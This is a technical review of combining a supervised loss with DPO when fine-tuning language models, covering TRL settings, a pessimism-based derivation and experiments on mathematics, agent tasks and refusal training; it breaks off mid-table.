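TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, treats the supervised loss as one of several losses that developers can combine. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for this part of the library, standard DPO has the name "sigmoid" and the supervised loss on the chosen response has the name "sft". The settings for Iterative RPO are:

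`loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"], loss_weights=[1.0, 1.0]`

If a developer lists both losses and gives no weights, TRL sets each weight to 1. The documentation defines "sft" as the negative log-likelihood loss and does not specify whether it is a sum or an average. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* had a single setting for this purpose, `rpo_alpha`, which is not in the current list. Swift still has an `rpo_alpha` setting and describes it as a way to make training more stable.

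These settings cover only the loss. Iterative RPO also has the model write new solutions in every round, and developers who use TRL have to program that loop themselves. Developers also cannot combine losses while using Liger Kernel, a memory-saving add-on, because it supports only one loss at a time. TRL records the log-probabilities and implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses separately during training, so a developer can see whether the chosen responses are losing probability while the margin grows.

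Other libraries have different defaults. AgileRL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* lists a default weight of 1 for the supervised term, while Twinkle's *DPO Loss* lists 0, which turns the term off. An example command in NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* sets the weight to 0.1 and averages the DPO term over tokens. With that command's settings, β = 0.1 and a 500-token response, the supervised push would start at twice the DPO push if the supervised term is also averaged, and at 1,000 times if it is summed.

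## A derivation of the supervised term from reward uncertainty

Liu and colleagues derive the supervised term from a general principle for learning from limited data, and call the resulting method Regularized Preference Optimization. They start from the fact that a finite set of comparisons determines the reward only for outputs similar to those in the data. For other outputs, the estimated reward can be far too low or far too high. An estimate that is too low only keeps the policy away from an output, but a policy trained to maximise the estimated reward drifts towards outputs whose estimates are too high.

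### The pessimism principle

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning from fixed data is to judge each policy by a cautious estimate of its reward. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) explains why this works. Let V(π) be the average true reward of a policy, and let V_low(π) be an estimate that is never higher than V(π). If π̂ is the policy with the highest V_low, then for any other policy π*

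V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V_low(π*)

because V(π̂) ≥ V_low(π̂) ≥ V_low(π*). The right-hand side depends only on π*. The estimate therefore has to be accurate for one good policy, and it may be far too low for all the others.

V_low is hard to compute because nobody has a practical way to put reliable error bars on the outputs of a large neural network. Liu and colleagues instead use the fit to the preference data to limit how low the estimate can go.

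### From a worst-case reward to a supervised loss

Their objective is

maximise over π, minimise over r: η · ( E[ r(x,y) − r(x,y_b) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ) + L_BT(r)

Here y is an output of the policy, y_b is an output of a fixed baseline policy, and L_BT is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs. The positive number η sets the strength of the pessimism. For each policy, the inner minimisation finds a reward function that fits the comparisons but gives the policy little advantage over the baseline. The objective includes a baseline because comparisons only contain information about differences in reward.

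In the earlier example, a beat b once and nobody compared c with anything. We now assume that rewards range from 0 to 3 and that the baseline always writes a, and we ignore the KL penalty. A policy that always writes a has an advantage of zero under every reward function, so its score is the lowest possible Bradley-Terry loss, 0.05. A policy that always writes c scores 0.05 − 3η, because a reward of 0 for c fits the data as well as any other. Ordinary reward learning could equally give c a reward of 3.

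Solving this objective directly would require a new worst-case reward function for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the order, minimising over r on the outside and maximising over π on the inside. For a fixed r, the inner problem is the standard RLHF objective, so its solution is the optimal policy π_r from the derivation of DPO. Its value is the average of β log Z_r(x), where Z_r is the partition function for r. This leaves

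minimise over r: η · E[ β log Z_r(x) − r(x,y_b) ] + L_BT(r)

The last step is the substitution that DPO uses, r = β log( π_r / π_ref ) + β log Z_r. In the bracket, the two terms with Z_r cancel and leave −β log( π_r(y_b|x) / π_ref(y_b|x) ). The Bradley-Terry loss becomes the DPO loss. Dropping the constant π_ref from the bracket gives

L = L_DPO − ηβ · E[ log π(y_b|x) ]

The second term is a supervised loss on the baseline's outputs with weight α = ηβ. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as these outputs, which gives the familiar combined loss. The extra term adds almost no computation, because DPO already uses the log-likelihood of each chosen response.

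Before the substitution, the bracket is the largest KL-penalised reward that any policy could earn under r, minus the baseline's reward. The supervised term therefore penalises reward functions under which a policy could score much higher than the chosen responses.

Two other groups published similar derivations in the same month, May 2024. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) penalises the value of the best policy under each reward function. It fixes the level of the reward by requiring it to average zero over a "calibration policy", which serves as the baseline. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this version and notes that, because of the calibration, adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt does not change the penalty. Fisch and colleagues show that adding a similar penalty to DPO amounts to optimising against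 the worst reward function among those that nearly minimise the DPO loss. This set includes functions with finite rewards, because pushing rewards towards infinity barely lowers the loss after a certain point.

Cen and colleagues also find that the sign of the term should flip when developers can collect new comparisons during training. Optimism helps in that setting because trying an overrated output produces the data needed to correct the mistake. Iterative RPO generates new pairs in every round but still adds the supervised term with the pessimistic sign, so this theory does not fully explain that method.

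### What the guarantee promises

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy, N the number of preference pairs, and R the range of the rewards. Liu and colleagues set both η and β in proportion to 1/√N. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that solves their original objective satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL( π* ‖ π_ref ) ] / ( 4√N )

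for a policy π* that the data cover. The quantity ι grows with the variety of reward functions under consideration and with the confidence required. Four times as many pairs halve the bound, as long as the other quantities stay the same.

The number C measures coverage. Write e(y) for the error of a candidate reward function on output y. Then C is the largest value, over all candidate functions, of

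E[ e(y) − e(y_b) ] / √( E_data[ ( e(y₁) − e(y₂) )² ] )

where y comes from π*, y_b from the baseline, and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses in a pair. C is small if every reward function that is accurate on the data is also accurate when comparing π* with the baseline.

Suppose that the baseline always writes a, that every pair compares a with one other output, and that the errors on different outputs are unrelated. For a policy that always writes one of the other outputs, C is 1 divided by the square root of that output's share of the pairs:

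| Output of π* | Share of pairs | C | C² + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 90% | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| c | 9% | 3.3 | 12 |
| d | 1% | 10 | 101 |
| e | 0% | infinite | infinite |

The bound is tight if b is the best output, even though the data contain almost nothing about d and e, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find e if that is the best output. Plain DPO has no comparable guarantee, because its known error bounds require much broader coverage.

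When the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the data must support comparisons between those responses and the outputs of π*. Liu and colleagues argue that they do when the two responses in a pair are close enough in quality for either to win. In mathematics data, each pair contains one correct solution, which always wins, so two correct solutions are never compared directly. C can still be finite if developers have compared two correct solutions with the same wrong one, because those two reward differences determine the difference between the correct solutions.

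Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, accept that DPO with a supervised term has such a guarantee, but object that the guarantee requires a baseline the data cover well. Developers often don't know the distribution behind their data. In UltraFeedback, for example, some responses come from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. The objection is weaker when the chosen responses are the baseline. The supervised term needs only samples from the baseline, not their probabilities, and the data cover this baseline well because no response can be more than twice as common among the chosen responses as in the whole dataset.

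### From the theorem to real training

The factor (1 + e^R)² makes the bound very loose unless the reward range is small. The shortfall cannot exceed R, so the bound is informative only when it is below R. The last column below shows how many pairs are needed to bring it below R, with C and ι set optimistically to 1 and the KL term left out.

| Reward range R | How often judges prefer the best output to the worst | (1 + e^R)² | Pairs needed |
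|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14 | 290 |
| 3 | 95% | 445 | 33,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,000 | 30 million |

UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts. Tasks with checkable answers are even worse, because a program that checks answers always ranks a correct solution above a wrong one, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), exponential dependence on the reward range is intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and appears in all earlier work, so this weakness is not specific to the supervised term.

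The theorem also prescribes a weight that developers do not use. Since η and β each shrink as 1/√N, their product shrinks as 1/N:

ηβ = √24 · ι / ( (1 + e^R)² · N )

With R = 1, ι = 1 and 60,000 pairs, the weight is about 0.000006. Liu and colleagues instead chose η = 0.005 by comparing results on held-out data. With β = 0.01, the formula gives a weight of 0.00005, but Hugging Face lists the weight as 0.005. Liu and colleagues used the same η for UltraFeedback and for a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, although under the theorem, η should be about three times as large for the smaller dataset.

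The weight should fall as data accumulate because the reward becomes less uncertain. A fixed weight keeps pulling the policy towards the chosen responses however many comparisons there are. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *LatentCP-DPO* for a different form of pessimism, which uses a separate calibration dataset to set a range of plausible rewards. If that dataset stays the same size, the resulting bias can persist however many examples the policy trains on.

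The most serious dispute concerns the swap of maximum and minimum. The swap requires, roughly, that for any two reward functions in the class, the class also contains one that can stand in for their average. Linear reward models meet this condition, but neural networks generally do not, because a single network of the same size usually cannot compute the average of two networks' outputs exactly.

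Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without this condition. In their counterexample, the class contains only two reward functions, and their average is not in the class. The first function is the true one. The table shows the counterexample's main prompt for a dataset of 100 pairs, with the resulting policies at β = 0.05.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward 1 (true) | Reward 2 | Best policy for reward 2 | Best policy for the average |
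|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With a probability of at least 6%, neither B nor C appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit the pairs equally well. The supervised term cannot separate them either, because their best policies give the same probabilities to A and D. Training may therefore settle on the second function and produce a policy that almost always writes C, which is worthless. A policy that always wrote A would earn 0.5, and the data cover A well. Changing the weight of the supervised term does not help. A large enough β avoids this failure, but it keeps the policy so close to the reference model that the policy loses reward on a second prompt.

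If the class included the average, the supervised term would select it, and the policy would write A 98% of the time. The original objective, before the swap, also handles this case because it evaluates each policy under both reward functions.

The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for the combined loss. It is weaker evidence of how often the loss fails in practice, because it depends on a class of only two functions, an unlucky dataset and a tie broken the wrong way. Huang and colleagues propose a different change to the DPO loss and prove a guarantee for it that doesn't require the condition on averages.

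### Experiments with Regularized Preference Optimization

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two series of chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr beta and Zephyr gemma. They trained the beta series on UltraFeedback and the gemma series on the smaller dataset. They used the same settings for DPO and their own method, except for the supervised term. Chosen responses kept a notably higher log-likelihood with the term than without it. The table gives scores on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to its own. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

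| | Reference model | DPO | Regularized Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Beta, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

The supervised term improved every score, but by much less than DPO had improved on the reference model. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, GPT-4 judged the new method's response better than DPO's 56% of the time in the beta series and 54% in the gemma series. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither is clearly different from an even split.

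For mathematics, reasoning and code, the researchers trained another Gemma model with a supervised term that was averaged over tokens and given a weight of 0.2. The models had to answer without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Accuracy (%) | Reference model | DPO | Regularized Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
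| ARC Challenge | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| MBPP Plus | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

The 4.6-point gain on GSM8K fits the view that the term matters most where few answers are correct, but the same model did not improve on ARC Challenge or the standard MBPP test. Differences between training runs may also explain part of the gain, since the officially released gemma model, trained with plain DPO, scored 47.3% on GSM8K.

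These results do not show that reward uncertainty is the reason the term works, because the term's direct effect on the gradient would also keep chosen responses likely. A sharper test would be to train models on datasets of different sizes and check whether the best weight for the term falls as the number of pairs grows, as the theorem predicts.

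## Experiments on mathematics and agent tasks

The most direct evidence for the supervised term comes from two 2024 papers in which researchers trained the same model with and without the term, then measured success at the task itself. Pang and colleagues tested Iterative RPO on mathematics and science questions. Xiong and colleagues tested agents with a method called Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR). Both groups used Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023, so the scores are dated, but the differences between runs that share a starting model are still informative.

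### Iterative RPO on school mathematics

The main experiment used GSM8K, whose training set has about 7,500 problems. Pang and colleagues paired correct solutions by Llama-2-70B-Chat with incorrect ones, producing 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained on these pairs with α = 1 and β = 0.1 for at most 5,000 steps, and picked the number of steps by testing on 1,000 held-out problems. For comparison, they also ran plain DPO on the same pairs and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone.

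| Training, one round | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Supervised, on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| Supervised, on chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Supervised on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with supervised term | 73.1 |
| Supervised on chosen solutions, then DPO with supervised term | 73.1 |

Adding the supervised loss term to plain DPO raised the GSM8K score by 11.3 points. The test set has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the choice of test problems cannot explain the gap.

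Supervised training on the chosen solutions brought the model to 65.2%. Plain DPO after this training lowered the score to 60.3%, while DPO with the supervised loss added raised it to 73.1%. Both runs had already trained on the same solutions with the same supervised loss, so the benefit depends on keeping that loss active during DPO.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of the combined loss. Pang and colleagues tried four values of α and four of β, but they don't describe a separate search for the best plain DPO settings. A lower learning rate for plain DPO might have narrowed the gap.

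Repeating the procedure with new solutions from the improved model raised accuracy to 78.0% in the second round, 81.1% in the third and 81.6% in the fourth. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so most of the second-round gain came from updating the model rather than from extra data. The model made fewer mistakes by the third round, so the researchers sampled more randomly to try to get enough wrong solutions. They compared the combined loss with plain DPO only in the first round, so the later scores do not show how much the supervised term contributes over several rounds.

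### Likelihood curves and accuracy

The table compares the trends in the log-likelihoods of the paired solutions with the resulting accuracy.

| Training | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on chosen solutions | Rise | Rise, and stay close to the correct ones | 65.2 |
| DPO | Fall | Fall faster | 61.8 |
| DPO with supervised term | Rise | Fall | 73.1 |

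Supervised training makes the incorrect solutions more likely because they share much of their text with the correct ones. In one GSM8K problem, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. A correct and an incorrect solution may both give 24 clips for May and differ only in the total. Training on the correct solution raises the probability of the shared steps, which make up most of the incorrect solution.

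If a correct solution and an incorrect one both become three times as likely, the odds between them stay the same. Accuracy can then improve only if other outputs, such as answers in the wrong format, become less likely. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is why supervised training performs worse than the combined loss, which makes the correct solution more likely and also increases its odds over the incorrect one.

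The curves don't reliably predict accuracy, however. Plain DPO improved accuracy by 6.2 points while the correct solutions in the dataset lost probability. Supervised training on human-written solutions improved it by 7.9 points while barely changing the probability of those same solutions. Each curve tracks the probability of particular wordings, and the model can become more accurate by writing other correct solutions. The curves are therefore consistent with falling likelihoods having limited plain DPO's accuracy gain, but they don't establish it.

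### Science questions and competition problems

Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, whose science questions usually have four answer choices, and on the much harder competition problems in MATH.

| Accuracy after one round (%) | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.8 | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, on chosen solutions | 79.8 | 65.2 | 16.8 |
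| DPO | 82.8 | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised on chosen solutions, then DPO | 83.5 | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 84.8 | 73.1 | 17.7 |

Plain DPO was less accurate than the combined loss on all three datasets, by a relative 2% on ARC, 15% on GSM8K and 30% on MATH. This order fits the earlier estimate that displaced probability goes mostly to correct answers when the model already answers correctly most of the time, and mostly to errors when it rarely does. However, there are only three datasets, and they differ in more than difficulty.

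The likelihood curves for MATH fit this explanation less well. Under plain DPO, the log-likelihood of the chosen solutions rose slightly, whereas on GSM8K it fell. Accuracy still ended no higher than it started. Plain DPO can therefore fail even when the chosen solutions do not become less likely. It may fail because it reinforces correct solutions too little, as Lin and Han concluded from their experiment with Qwen3-8B.

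The table also shows that the contribution of each part of the loss varies by task. On MATH, imitation alone reached 16.8%, and adding the preference pairs raised that by only 0.9 points. On ARC, plain DPO did better than imitation. The combination beat both by a wide margin only on GSM8K.

Both solutions in each of these pairs were initially reasonably likely, because the model had written nearly all of them itself. Pang and colleagues do not know whether the supervised term is necessary when the data come from another source. The agent experiments are relevant to that question because their chosen trajectories come from experts.

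### IPR on shopping, databases and household tasks

Xiong and colleagues added the supervised term because correct actions are much scarcer than incorrect ones in agent tasks. They trained Llama-2-7B in three simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop with 1.8 million products and must buy one that matches a description. The reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how many of the requested features the product has and whether it is within the price limit. In InterCodeSQL, the agent answers questions by writing database queries. Its reward is the number of correct records it returns, divided by the number of records that appear in either its answer or the correct one. For example, if it returns three records, two of them correct, and the correct answer has four, the reward is 2/5. In ALFWorld, the agent carries out household tasks described in text, such as cooling a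 potato and putting it in the microwave. It earns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 1,500 to 2,900 expert trajectories per environment. For WebShop they kept any trajectory with a reward above 0.7, so some of the purchases the agent learned to imitate were imperfect. In each round of IPR, they then compared the agent's actions with the expert's, step by step, to find the agent's mistakes. In ALFWorld, an action counted as a mistake only if five attempts to finish the task after it produced at least three fewer successes than five attempts after the expert's action.

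The loss is the sum of three parts with equal weight:

L = L_DPO(whole trajectories) + L_DPO(continuations after a mistake) + L_SFT(expert trajectories)

Xiong and colleagues removed each part in turn. The scores are average rewards multiplied by 100, and the ALFWorld column covers 134 tasks unlike those in training.

| | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
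| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without DPO on whole trajectories | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without DPO on continuations | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without supervised term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

Removing the supervised term hurt performance the most in every environment. Without it, the agent did about as well as the starting model in WebShop and ALFWorld, and far worse in InterCodeSQL. Imitation alone does not explain the gains of full IPR. A method that fine-tuned the model on its own successful trajectories as well as the expert's scored only 63.6, 56.3 and 66.4.

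An agent also has the most ways to go wrong in InterCodeSQL, where a database query can be almost any text. In WebShop or ALFWorld, it picks from 8 or 13 types of action. The argument about scarce correct actions therefore predicts the large drop in InterCodeSQL. But a model that had merely stopped writing valid queries would produce the same drop, and Xiong and colleagues report no likelihoods that would help distinguish the two explanations.

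The smaller gaps are less certain. A WebShop score averages 200 rewards between 0 and 1, so its standard error can be as high as 3.5 points. The gap in ALFWorld is 13 tasks. The scores for full IPR are also the best from several rounds, chosen by their results on the test tasks. After one round, the method scored only 63.6, 56.6 and 68.7. If the ablated versions had trained for just one round, the supervised term would add 1.8 points in WebShop instead of 9.5. They probably trained for longer, because the version without DPO on whole trajectories scored 70.2 in WebShop, but the paper does not say how many rounds they used.

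Xiong and colleagues tried only one weight on the supervised term, which made the term several times as strong as the DPO losses at the start of training. They compared this weight with leaving the term out, so the experiment does not show whether a much smaller weight would have been enough.

### Plain DPO on the same agent tasks

One of the methods that IPR outperformed, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), had no supervised term. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it a few months earlier. The agent first learns from expert trajectories by supervised fine-tuning. It then attempts each training task once, and the program pairs its attempt with the expert's if the two earned different rewards. The loss on these pairs is standard DPO, both in the paper and in the guide to its released code.

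In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, ETO averaged 66.4 across the environments, against 60.6 for supervised fine-tuning and 69.4 for IPR. These averages include a second set of ALFWorld tasks, similar to those in training. ETO's gain over supervised fine-tuning is slightly too large, because its WebShop and ALFWorld scores are identical to those in *Trial and Error*, where the supervised WebShop agent scored 63.1, not 60.2. Measured against that agent, from which its training started, ETO gained 4.3 points in WebShop instead of 7.2.

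ETO did even better in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where expert trajectories average 14 turns. On unfamiliar task variations, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water, the average reward rose from 53.0 to 65.0. Plain DPO can therefore help an agent in long tasks where most actions are wrong.

ETO needed a supervised stage first. When Song and colleagues skipped the expert trajectories and trained the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs of its own attempts, its WebShop reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Supervised training on its best attempts raised the reward to 48.4, and ETO then raised it to 51.2.

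### Why IPR does worse than ETO without the term

Without its supervised term, IPR trains on whole trajectories with the same loss as ETO, and adds a second DPO loss on the continuations. This version still scored 5.6 points lower than ETO on WebShop, 7.5 lower on ALFWorld and 25.5 lower on InterCodeSQL.

The learning rate is a likely cause. ETO used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO, while Xiong and colleagues searched from 1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times ETO's rate, to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Both used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales gradients, so a learning rate ten times as high moves the parameters roughly ten times as far in each step. ETO's supervised stage also used 1 × 10⁻⁵. That rate can work when a supervised term dominates the loss, but it may be far too high for the DPO losses that remain when the term is removed.

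The pairs built around single steps are another likely cause. Song and colleagues tried such pairs in WebShop, with plain DPO:

| Pairs | Learning rate | β | WebShop reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised starting model) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole trajectories | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single steps | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single steps | 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 64.3 |

Training on single steps at the usual learning rate made the agent collapse. Cutting the rate to a tenth and increasing β prevented the collapse but did not improve the agent. Training on a mixture of both kinds of pair is the closest match to IPR without its supervised term. The two results are similar, at 64.3 and 61.8, and each is within two points of its own starting model.

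Song and colleagues suspect that step-level training is unstable because the final reward of one attempt is a poor measure of a single action's quality. IPR estimates that quality more carefully, but when Xiong and colleagues checked its step rewards in WebShop against hand-written scoring rules, the two agreed on which action was better in at most 82% of pairs. In a mislabelled pair, DPO pushes down the probability of the better action. The supervised term uses only expert trajectories, so these errors do not affect it, and it can offset some of the damage.

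The number of training rounds may matter too. ETO's results began to decline after two rounds in WebShop and ScienceWorld, and in ALFWorld the agent was worse after the second round than the supervised model it started from. IPR kept improving until its third or fourth round. IPR's supervised loss term may have delayed the decline, although IPR also finds new mistakes along the expert's path in every round, which gives it more varied data.

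The ablation therefore shows that IPR needs the supervised term at the settings Xiong and colleagues chose, but not that agents need it in general. Running IPR without the term at ETO's learning rate would distinguish these claims, but neither paper includes such a run.

### Later agents trained with the combined loss

By 2025 some researchers were using the supervised term as a standard precaution. Tajwar and colleagues took the combined loss from Iterative RPO, with a weight of 1 on the supervised term, for PAPRIKA, their method for teaching a model to gather information across ten groups of games and puzzles. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 17,181 successful trajectories, then trained it with the combined loss on 5,260 preference pairs. The average success rate rose by 47% of its original value. Scores on six standard tests of general ability, including mathematics and instruction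 following, changed by at most one point.

Tajwar and colleagues compared the model after supervised training with the model after both stages on four of the task groups, and the second stage helped on all four. This is evidence that the model learns something from failed trajectories beyond what it learns by imitation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the supervised term, because the second stage uses both losses.

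They used one pair per task because several pairs for the same task had caused more likelihood displacement. Pang and colleagues drew ten pairs from each mathematics problem, which may be one reason plain DPO lowered the probability of correct solutions in their experiment.

*Agentic-DPO* reports larger gains over supervised fine-tuning. On a simulated shop customer service task from τ-bench, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model succeeded 21.7% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 41.4% after the full method. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model repeatedly attempts the whole task, reached 40.0%. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, a 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 57.1% to 90.9%.

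The supervised loss initially affects training far more than the DPO loss, so it is surprising that the method nearly doubles the success rate of supervised training alone. Part of the gain may come from showing the model each decision in several formats during training, such as a line of text or a structured list, so that it learns which action to take and not just how to write it. The main comparison with supervised fine-tuning includes both this change and the DPO loss. The paper's analysis predicts that removing the supervised term would make results vary more between training runs.

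### Mixed results on newer models

Recent comparisons on mathematics are less favourable to the supervised term. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained three newer models on their own solutions to MATH problems, eight per problem. The baselines include plain DPO and the Iterative RPO loss, both applied to a fixed dataset without further rounds. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

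| Average accuracy (%) | Starting model | Supervised | DPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.75 | 40.79 | 47.85 | 45.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.56 | 45.73 | 45.58 | 45.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.63 | 28.96 | 29.66 | 29.49 |

The supervised loss term lowered the average by 2.55 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and made almost no difference for the other two models. In every row, the combined loss scored between supervised training and plain DPO. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the combined loss had scored above both on all three tasks.

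In the Qwen3 model, the supervised loss term improved accuracy only on the easiest test, GSM8K, where it rose from 85.1% to 88.6%. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 64.7% on a set of 500 MATH problems and from 39.4% to 33.5% on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. If the term were most useful where correct answers are scarcest, accuracy should have risen more on the harder tests.

The starting model may explain part of the difference from the 2024 results. Llama-2-70B-Chat solved 12.5% of the MATH test problems before training, and plain DPO did not improve on that. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 57% of the 500 MATH problems, and plain DPO raised this to 69%. When a model already solves most of the training problems, more of the displaced probability should move to correct solutions. A supervised term would then have less to correct, but it would still push the model towards copying particular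 solutions.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) reports a similar pattern, though its preference data came from HelpSteer2, a set of general conversations. Plain DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy on GSM8K from 37.1% to 32.5%, while DPO with supervised fine-tuning raised it to 42.1%. In another setting, the model began at 75.3%, and plain DPO raised accuracy to 76.4% while the combination lowered it to 74.7%. The combination also scored 5.9 points lower than plain DPO on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

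The term can help even a strong starting model, since Qwen3-4B-Base began at 75.5% on GSM8K and still gained from the term on that benchmark. Oh and colleagues report only one entry per loss for each model, so their comparison cannot show how the gap depends on α.

### Weakening the push on wrong solutions

Oh and colleagues do find that the problem the supervised loss term is meant to solve occurs in mathematics. They measured gradients on MATH and on two datasets of shorter texts, film reviews and conversations. The gradients of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped much more on MATH, and those of the incorrect solutions had larger norms. According to the entanglement formula, the chosen response loses probability under these conditions.

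Their own remedy weakens the push against wrong solutions before it does much harm, without adding a supervised term. It builds on a simple objective that raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones, weighting each solution by its average probability per token (a geometric mean). A wrong solution therefore has less influence once it has become unlikely, but by then the steps it shares with correct solutions may have become unlikely too. Under this simple objective, the correct solutions lost probability throughout training. Accuracy still improved at first, and dropped sharply only after about 14,000 steps.

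Future Policy Approximation (FPA) replaces the current probability in the weight with a forecast. It assumes that training will continue in the direction it has taken so far, and estimates each token's future probability as

π_future ∝ π^(1+λ) / π_ref^λ

where λ sets how far ahead to look. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the one in the wrong solution has fallen from a probability of 0.8 to 0.7. The simple objective gives it a weight of 0.7. With λ = 2, the forecast is 0.44, so the push against it weakens much sooner.

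FPA averaged 51.77% on Qwen3-4B-Base, 49.39% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 30.86% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, higher than DPO with or without the supervised term on all three models. It also kept the log-likelihood of correct solutions roughly stable.

Further tests on Qwen3-4B-Base indicate where the gain comes from. The simple objective alone averaged 46.26%. Halving the penalty on all wrong solutions gave 45.09%, so a uniformly weaker penalty does not help. Using the forecast only for wrong solutions gave 47.89%. Using it only for correct solutions reduced the average to 18.56%. The correct solutions were losing probability, the forecast extrapolated that fall, and the lower weights then weakened the updates that should have reversed it.

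## Limits of the supervised term and other remedies

The supervised term protects the likelihood of one response in each pair. Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests and found that protecting this likelihood is not always the best remedy.

### Training a model to refuse

The two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both refused or both complied, a reward model chose the better one. The researchers then ran DPO on these pairs solely to train refusal, without trying to keep the models helpful.

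After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly pushed one refusal down relative to another. This resembles the one-word experiment, in which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

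Adding the supervised term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but Razin and colleagues raised the rates further by keeping the original loss and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. CHES is their measure of how similar two responses are inside the model. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back.

The supervised term may have done less because of the make-up of the pairs. If Llama's sampled responses refused at its overall rate of 74.4%, and over 70% of pairs held two refusals, then fewer than 9% of pairs held one refusal and one compliant response, and at least 21% held two compliant responses. In those pairs with two compliant responses, the chosen response was unsafe, and the supervised term made it more likely. The filter removes most of these pairs, because pairs of the same kind tended to have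 higher scores than mixed pairs.

### Sensitivity to the weight

*Rethinking DPO* argues that a weight large enough to correct DPO also lets the supervised term take over. It maps the combined loss for a pair whose chosen and rejected responses start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the map looks much like that of plain DPO. At α = 1 the loss favours a likely chosen response, and at α = 10 the supervised term swamps everything else. Two changes to the policy show where the difference comes from. With β = 0.1, they reduce the loss by these amounts:

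| Change | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
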